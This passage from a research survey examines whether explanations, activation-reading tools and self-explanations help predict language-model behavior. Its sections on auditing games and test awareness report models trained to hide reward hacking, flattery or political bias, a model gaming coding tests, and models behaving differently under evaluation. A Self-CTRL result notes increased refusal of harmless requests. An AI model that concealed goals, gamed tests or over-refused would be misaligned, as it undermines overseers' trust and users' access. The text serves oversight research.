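The average for C is probably somewhat too low, because many of the laboratory papers did not report it and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of 0.08 from earlier research and leaves C out of its analysis because it is so small. Dawes and colleagues go further and say that the part of judgment a linear formula misses is unrelated to accuracy, which is too strong for some settings. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with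 expert judges, and 0.13 where judges had to find or assess the facts themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that these judges were using information that the researchers had left out of the formulas. Knowing about a broken leg would raise C in the same way. Even so, the overseer in the example needs a C nearly twice the average for experts.

Having more facts also seems to make it harder to weight them well. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three facts and 0.71 in tasks with more, while consistency was unrelated to the number of facts. These averages compare different tasks, so they don't show what happens when the same judge receives an additional fact. Still, the example's drop in G from 0.95 to 0.90 seems modest by comparison.

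A Pennsylvania study that Dawes and colleagues describe shows that someone who knows a lot about a case may still predict its outcome poorly. Parole interviewers had prisoners' records and also questioned the prisoners in person. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers' ratings correlated at most 0.06 with these outcomes, while a formula that used the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers because the parole board followed their recommendations in all but one case, so few of the prisoners they thought most dangerous were released and there was little chance to test those predictions. Their ratings of how likely someone was to commit assault also had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of any new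 crimes.

Explanations can also raise accuracy through the other terms. If the narrative contains a fact that the overseer can record and add to the formula, Re may rise. If Re rose to 0.75 while G and Rs kept their original values, accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.64. Learning how the facts relate to the outcome can raise G. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges learned most when someone gave them this information, such as the correct weight for each fact. They found no evidence that learning the outcome of each case, or seeing a description of their own weights, helped judges. An overseer may therefore gain more from a table of how often each kind of explanation preceded a violation than from being told after each case whether the prediction was right.

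Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a correlation implicitly gives equal weight to errors in both directions. The equation has this limitation, and so do simple counts of correct predictions.

### Measuring the information in an explanation

When an explanation fails to help people, researchers can check whether it contained useful information by giving it instead to a program that learns from data how best to use it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a general method called SimEvals. It was meant to help researchers decide which explanations were worth testing on people, since human studies are slow and expensive.

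The researcher assembles a large set of questions, each with the material a participant would see and the correct answer. In a test of forward simulation, for example, the material is an input with its explanation, and the answer is the target model's output. The researcher trains a machine learning program on some of the questions and uses its accuracy on the rest to measure how much usable information the material contains. The researcher repeats this for each type of explanation and compares the scores.

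Chen and colleagues also applied the method to two other tasks. In one, the program predicted whether the target model's output would rise if a particular input feature increased. The questions covered many target models, so the program could not simply memorize how one behaved. In the other task, the program had to detect whether a model's training data contained a systematic error, such as missing values filled in with averages. Across the three tasks, when one explanation gave the program a significantly higher score than another, people's scores showed a similar gap. The forward simulation results agreed with Hase and Bansal's study of human participants.

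The program's score is not a forecast of how well people will do, because the program has none of their biases and can train on far more examples than a person would study. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look only at large differences between explanations. A low score is good evidence that an explanation contains little information relevant to the task, at least in a form the program can learn to use, but people may or may not be able to use an explanation that scores high. As in any test of uplift, the researcher also needs a baseline, which here is a program trained on the same material without the explanation.

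### What an explanation is worth for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the ideal reasoner of Good's theorem as a benchmark. The paper first shows that if an explanation is computed from the input and the model's output, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it, because such a reasoner could work out everything the explanation implies about the outcome without seeing it. Anyone who offers people this kind of explanation is therefore assuming that they are not ideal reasoners.

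The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the ideal reasoner already knows how often each outcome occurs with each combination of input and output. An overseer of a new AI system doesn't know these frequencies, so an explanation that points to what matters may save hundreds of trials, even though someone with unlimited data and time wouldn't need it.

Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

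- theoretic value = the best possible score with all the evidence − the best possible score with only the base rate
- human-complementary value = the best possible score with all the evidence − the best possible score from people's unaided decisions
- behavioral value = people's score with the explanation − their score without it

The theoretic value measures how much anyone could gain by telling the cases apart, regardless of the explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can improve much on the base rate. The human-complementary value measures how much useful information people's own decisions leave out. To calculate it, the researcher gives those decisions to an ideal reasoner who knows how often each kind of decision is right. In the hiring example, the overseer who follows every warning gets 885 decisions right. An ideal reasoner who sees only the overseer's predictions would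 get 950 right, because it would know that "violation" is correct just 24% of the time.

The behavioral value is the ordinary uplift, and it is easier to interpret alongside the other two. If it exceeds the theoretic value, people must have been doing worse than the base rate before they saw the explanation. For example, if a new explanation persuades the overseer to stop predicting violations, accuracy rises from 88.5% to 95%, but telling the overseer the base rate could have had the same effect.

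The best possible score is hard to estimate when the evidence is text or images. Every text in a data set may be unique, so a program can match each one to its outcome and appear to predict perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and checking the predictions on cases held back from the analysis, so their estimates depend on how well the groups preserve what matters for the prediction.

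They applied the measures to two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with an AI system's help. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and without explanations they did little better than they could have using the base rate alone. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI system raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, so much of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading or more trust in the AI system.

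In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Almost none of the explanations contained information beyond what the participants' own decisions already reflected, so Guo and colleagues argue that a small pilot without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result. Both experiments measured whether people classified the texts correctly, not whether they could predict what the AI system would do.

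Guo and colleagues also criticize methods that, like SimEvals, judge an explanation by its own predictive content. A note that the AI system is often wrong is the same for every case, so by itself it cannot help people tell cases apart. But it could improve their decisions by making them rely more on their own knowledge.

In their last test, which is closer to oversight, they trained two language models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. They then asked Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human reader, to judge which kind of training a model had received. The explanations listed the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate features. Three features contained nearly all the information available for the task, but Qwen3-14B gained only 2 points of accuracy from three features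 and 4 points from five. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest training readers to use the information better. Human readers might have used the same lists better or worse than Qwen3-14B did.

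## Descriptions of a model's internal activity

A transcript records what a language model read and wrote, but not the network's activity in between. A tool that describes this activity in words could give an overseer information that the transcript lacks. In a large 2026 test, three such tools did not help predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. But similar tools have helped investigators find behaviors that other researchers had trained a model to hide.

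### Three tools that turn activations into words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation also contains information about the text before the token. The model uses these numbers to predict the next token, but a person can't tell what they mean by looking at them.

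A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into parts that people can label. This is necessary because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, models seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, so each number plays a part in many features. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse one has to do so by adding up a few items from a large fixed dictionary:

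activation ≈ s₁ × d₁ + s₂ × d₂ + s₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, and each s is that feature's strength in this activation. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers, or a language model they use, label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. For a résumé, the output might be a list of labels such as "management experience" and "foreign languages".

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and added the target model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a movie review was positive, what instructions the target model had received, or which words came just before or after the activation. A user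 can then ask the oracle any question, but a capable language model can guess a plausible answer without reading the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles often gave vague answers and made up details when pressed for specifics. Many of their apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery accurate, which the researchers measured as

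variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the recovered activations) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0 and perfect recovery would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end it. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house", which showed that the description had captured something that influenced the output.

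However, nothing in this training checks whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true accounts of an activation won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of themselves that contained one, two or four false claims. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, an autoencoder that began its training on implausible statements recovered activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Better training may help. In *Understanding Confabulation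 and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of false claims by training on the whole range of activations that fit a description, rather than on a single one.

### How CHIVE finds odd behaviors and their causes

To test whether such tools improve predictions, researchers need many behaviors whose causes they can check. Earlier studies mostly planted the cause themselves, for instance by adding a hint to an exam question. Karvonen and colleagues wanted behaviors that arise in ordinary use, so for *Would this change your answer?* they built CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

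1. The target model responds 30 times to each of 4,714 prompts. About nine in ten prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are. If it finds an odd behavior in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, it writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behavior in a single response.
3. An investigating agent, also Opus 4.6, thinks of possible causes and edits the prompt to test them. The target model responds 30 times to each edited prompt, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response. The agent usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
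4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

One user had asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then stated that the function returned 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

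Further edits suggest that Gemma followed what the parameter names imply instead of its own arithmetic. It still got the range wrong about 57% of the time when the names were "upper" and "lower", but only about 10% of the time when they were "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. When a comment in the code explained what the two parameters did, the error rate was still 73%.

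From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues took up to two edits that changed the behavior and two that did not, using the thresholds of 50 and 15 percentage points described earlier. The ineffective edits are hard test items because the agent had selected each one as promising enough to try. Any errors in the agent's explanation don't affect the test, because the correct answers come from counting the target model's responses.

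For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims that an edit would change a behavior. The researchers kept 1,294 for the main test, after removing claims with vague causes, claims whose edits had effects they could not reproduce, and claims whose edits changed more than one thing. The edit changed the behavior in 682 of these and did not in the other 612.

### The tools gave no uplift

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a description of the edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 points. In the other conditions, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle about any passage, or choose up to 32 tokens at a time and receive either a written description of each activation or its 15 strongest labeled features. Karvonen and colleagues then repeated the test with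 predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the AUROC for each predictor and condition.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor. The tools made very little difference for Opus and GPT-5.5, but Gemini did much worse with either autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a judgment based on good evidence.

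The researchers tried hard to get better results from the tools. They varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, but each change in Opus's AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004, with a margin of error that included zero. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the natural-language autoencoder's output for every token at once. They also ran another model, Claude Fable 5, overnight to optimize the prompts and settings for each tool. None of this produced any uplift, and neither did restoring the claims they had filtered out or switching to a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B.

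In one more version, Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The predictor's AUROC from the transcript alone was now 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. The limited room for improvement does not fully explain this, because the tools also didn't help on the claims where the predictor had been unsure, where its AUROC without them was 0.78.

### Why the predictions did not improve

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason mainly in the natural-language autoencoder's output, which is the easiest to read. For 479 claims in which the edit changed the behavior, they had a judge model search the descriptions for an explicit statement that the edited detail caused the behavior. It found one for 3 claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, not only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the detail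 and the behavior, but without connecting them. In the randomNum case, a description that mentions parameter names at one token and a range of numbers at another would leave the predictor to guess whether the names produced the error.

Weaker clues were common. At least one description supported the causal link in 47% of the claims where the link was real and in 30% of those where it was not. Without the transcript, finding such a clue would multiply the odds of a real link by about 1.6 (47/30), but the transcript already contained most of the same information. On the same claims, the clues alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript. Adding the clues to the transcript raised the AUROC by 0.001, so they had almost no incremental validity.

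Each tool reversed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behavior and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. These shifts roughly cancel, leaving a net loss of about 2 points.

If only 5% of edits changed the behavior and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, the autoencoder would raise accuracy from about 74% to 80%, but only because the predictor would predict a change less often, closer to the 5% base rate.

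The descriptions improved some individual predictions and worsened others. In one case where they helped, a user had pasted in code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from finished software, and Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to make the same mistake if it saw the expression without the surrounding code. From the transcript, it estimated 25%. The autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimization and never decompilers, which suggested a memorized association, and the predictor correctly raised its estimate to 72%.

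In another case, a user asked Gemma to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor noticed this in the transcript and gave a 56% probability that changing the default would change the answer. Then it read descriptions of Gemma's internal activity that mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. It wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its estimate to 32%.

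In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later tested whether a better autoencoder would solve the problem. They gave theirs activations from many layers and from earlier parts of the text, and penalized false claims. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, a judge model read the autoencoder's description and estimated whether the mark had caused the mistake. They checked this estimate against Qwen's answers to the same question without the mark. The improved autoencoder did better on most of the other tests, but not on this one.

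Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would do with a different input. An activation records one run of the network on one text. It may represent "the second option is marked" and "the answer is the second option" without representing what the answer would have been otherwise. Alternatively, the information may be there but help so little in reconstructing the activation that training doesn't favor it. Their results don't show which explanation is correct.

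### Why similar tools succeed in auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and investigators try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and three of four human teams discovered this.

Activation oracles have done well in a simpler game. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested one on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the conversation, so a reader of the transcript could only guess it from the model's behavior. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading or altering activations.

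Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural-language autoencoders on a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of scoring systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it did so. AI agents with the autoencoder could discover this underlying motive even without the training data. But the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found, and a sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help them.

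The broadest evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors between them, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The easiest models to audit had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On these models, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time by chatting alone and an average of 46.9% of the time with one of five tools that read or alter activations. The same tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

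The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collected the target model's responses, without looking inside the target model. The most successful tool raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% across all 56 models.

Even when a tool's output contained the right evidence, the agent often failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Here the agent had informative evidence and didn't use it, whereas in the CHIVE test most of the output added little.

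Karvonen and colleagues explain the different results by what an investigator has to find. Narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that the conversation does not account for, such as a secret word or a fictional study, and an investigator can succeed by looking for any such concept. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is usually an ordinary detail of the prompt, like the name "max". The predictor already has that detail, along with dozens of others, and needs to determine which one matters. A list of the concepts in an activation is well suited to finding an unexplained concept but poorly suited to singling out one detail of the prompt.

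This also limits what success in an auditing game can show about models in ordinary use. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviors implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely.

### Limits of the CHIVE test

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not alter them, because altering them and watching the effect would come close to running the experiment whose outcome they were supposed to predict. All three tools also work from activations alone. Methods that trace how parts of the network affect one another might reveal causal links that these tools miss.

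Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them, so an AUROC of 0.81 could be close to that maximum or far below it. CHIVE also selects behaviors that a clean edit can explain. These are the cases an overseer could settle by rerunning the target model.

Overseers need these tools more when no such experiment is available, for example when they want to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognized a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in 16 sets of test transcripts. In 7 of the sets, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, yet descriptions of its activations referred to one in more than 5% of transcripts. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the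 descriptions reflected something real. The descriptions provided information that the transcripts lacked, but the study did not measure whether it helps predict what the model does next. Karvonen and colleagues see their own negative result as a bad sign for cases that researchers can't check, because a tool that fails when they can check it is harder to trust.

### Generating hypotheses and testing them

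Defenders of these tools often argue that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers then test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this use and give the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

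Karvonen and colleagues asked whether a reader would have thought of such explanations anyway. They described the behavior in each of four published case studies, left out the cause, and asked two models for their five best guesses at it, ten times each. Both models predated the paper on natural-language autoencoders. The last two columns show how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

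| Behavior | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Mismatched training data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Chose the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeats an answer its own reasoning contradicts | Memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

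Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced their wording. The case studies are also weak evidence that the tool generates new ideas, because earlier research had already found that a Claude model plans its rhymes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected memorized answers before they applied the autoencoder. In the Russian case, the tool may still have saved time by drawing attention to one of several plausible explanations.

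Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always guess an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 tries. If so, the harder task is to tell which guess is right, which is what their test measures. They accept that the tools can help generate hypotheses in other settings, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual or investigating a model with an implanted behavior.

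*Why Did My Model Do That?* reaches a similar view from investigations of models that cheated, deceived or reported wrongdoing without being instructed to. The investigators found that editing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to test a hypothesis, though they warn that it can be hard to tell what an edit has actually changed. To generate hypotheses, they started by reading the model's written reasoning.

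## Models' explanations of their own answers

An overseer can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, takes almost no effort to obtain and requires no access to the model's activations. Whether it helps the overseer predict the model's other answers depends heavily on the kind of behavior it explains.

The first results came from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how accurately they could use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable. But the paper, as noted earlier, had no baseline.

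### The best evidence that self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues included a baseline in their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six contain records with 8 to 13 features each, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employee turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes.

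The researchers turned each record into a short description, such as one of a married saleswoman in her thirties with a low salary and a short commute. The target model decided whether the person was likely to leave their job soon and explained its decision. Five AI predictors then forecast the model's decision about a second real record that differed from the first in one or two features. They made this forecast both with and without the explanation.

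The explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 target models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table shows six of the models, including those with the lowest and highest NSG (the gain as a share of the possible improvement).

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% |
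| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Letting a model reason longer before answering made little difference. Training may matter more. In Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from several stages of training, NSG stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text, then rose while it learned to act as an assistant.

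The explanations of leading proprietary models also helped more when the model reported high confidence in its decision. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence, 8.9 at medium and 2.9 at low. Across all the models, stated confidence did not indicate whether the decision was correct, but an overseer could still use it to judge how much to rely on the explanation.

NSG varied widely between subjects, at 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations made predictions worse for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models. The worst reported NSG was −30.4%, for Gemma 3 12B.

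### What the explanations corrected

Without explanations, the predictors expected the target model to change its answer too often. When it gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, the rate fell to between 12% and 20%.

For the three weaker predictors, the drop averaged 17 points. If the target models kept their answers in two thirds of the pairs, this drop alone would add about 11 points to overall accuracy, nearly the whole gain these predictors made. A predictor could learn to expect fewer changes without seeing any explanation if it were told how often the target model keeps its answer. Mayne and colleagues did not test a baseline with that information, so their results don't show how much the explanations would add to it.

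Explanations improved the accuracy of the two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. Without explanations, the stronger predictors were right 78% and 79% of the time, about as often as the weaker ones were with explanations. This comparison is rough because the stronger predictors made far fewer predictions.

### Explanations that accompanied unanimous errors

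Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the dilemmas, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men and spared the women, but the explanation gave no reason to think that sex mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also appealed to a principle against active harm.

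An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. Its explanation didn't mention her race or marital status, but it predicted the opposite for an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced. Since both details changed at once, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

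But the figure of 5% to 15% probably overstates how often explanations mislead. The definition is based only on predictions made with the explanation, so it can include cases that all five predictors would have gotten wrong anyway. In those cases the explanation didn't help, but it didn't mislead anyone either. Hase and Potts's category of actively harmful reasoning avoids this problem because it requires the predictor to have been right without the reasoning.

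Random variation in the target model's answers also inflates the figure. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG ceiling of 78% means even the best possible predictor would be wrong about 6% of the time. All five predictors were wrong on 7.4% of Qwen's cases, so chance could account for many of these. Chance explains less for Gemma 3 27B, where the corresponding figures are about 3% and 6.2%.

The unanimous errors may arise because models are bad at describing how they use some of the medical and economic details that matter to the task. The errors do not seem to come mainly from models hiding a reliance on sensitive traits. In the income data, they were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when that trait stayed the same, but they were about one and a half times as common when education changed. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.8 times as common when the patient's radiation therapy status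 changed.

### Why AI predictors seemed to gain more than people

Hong and Roth tested both AI predictors and people in January 2026. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether mail carriers have a dangerous job, and predicted its answers to edited versions of the questions. They then made the predictions again, this time with GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance or to having seen the questions before. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

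Much of the difference between the volunteers' results and the AI predictors' gains of 15 to 30 points comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to answer every question, but the AI predictors could decline, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error.

In one condition, the stronger AI predictor, GPT-4.1, read GPT-4's reasoning and predicted its answers to follow-up questions:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
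|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 77% | 92% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 86% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 81% |

If GPT-4.1 had attempted 92% of the questions but stayed at 86% accuracy on them, its overall accuracy would have been 79%. So about 13 of the 15 points came from answering more often. That helps if the predictor could not have answered those questions otherwise. But if it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, the gain would have been only about 7 points, and better guesses could have made it smaller still.

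The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations helped them so little. An explanation was useful when it contained a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question, but often the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" and could not tell what GPT-4 would conclude once the conditions were different. In other cases, the follow-up question was so similar to the original that volunteers had already predicted the answer correctly.

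### Reasoning before the answer or a justification after it

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers or justify its answer afterward. Hong and Roth compared the two in June 2026, alongside the feature attributions described earlier. Three small target models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their exact answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning written before the answer raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, more than naming the most influential sentence did. A justification written afterward raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points. When another model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, they added only about 2 points, so readability was not what made an explanation useful.

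Whether reasoning or justifications are more useful varies across studies. The two were about equally useful in Hong and Roth's January experiment. For the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues studied, the explanation in the final answer was more useful than the preceding reasoning, although the reasoning was on average five times as long.

The large gains from reasoning in the June study may also have occurred because reasoning about one question can reveal the answer to another question about the same passage. In one published example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. The predictor could then easily infer that the target model would treat the question as unanswerable. Hong and Roth doubt that such leaks explain all of the gains, because small models trained on the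 reasoning also became better at imitating the target models' answers.

### Training models to give more predictive explanations

Developers can train a model to write explanations that better predict its behavior. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that a second model could use to predict their answers to changed questions. In one setting, the change was a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer B. Karvonen and colleagues report that the training led to a 35-point improvement in that setting but only a 2-point improvement on more general benchmark questions.

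Success with planted hints may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary use. Leading models have also largely stopped being misled by such hints. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 had started to ignore them reliably, and that the AI company Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Pres and colleagues trained a model to describe its general policy instead of the reasons for a single answer. In their method, Self-CTRL, the model states a rule for how it handles a category of requests, such as those that try to elicit hate speech. Separately, it responds to one such request. A panel of AI judges scores whether the response follows the rule. During explanation training, the model learns to state rules that earn higher scores, while its responses stay about the same.

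They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by having Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether Llama would refuse 400 borderline requests. Before training, reading Llama's rules made the predictions slightly worse, with an NSG of −9%. After training, reading the rules improved them, with an NSG of 81%. In a second test, Gemini wrote new requests that Llama's rules implied it would refuse. Llama refused only 36% of these before training and 92% after, when it still complied with 99% of the requests its rules allowed.

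These are the largest gains in this research, but they may come partly from rules that state a base rate in words. If a rule shows that the model complies with most requests in a category, the predictor can do well by predicting compliance every time. The baseline predictor had no record of the model's past behavior from which to learn this.

Self-CTRL can also keep the stated rules fixed and train the model to follow them. This cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, but the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The NSG fell to −29%, so the rules now misled Gemini more than before. The rules were still vague, and Gemini could interpret them differently from the judges used in training. Training both the rules and the behavior gave an NSG of 66% and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

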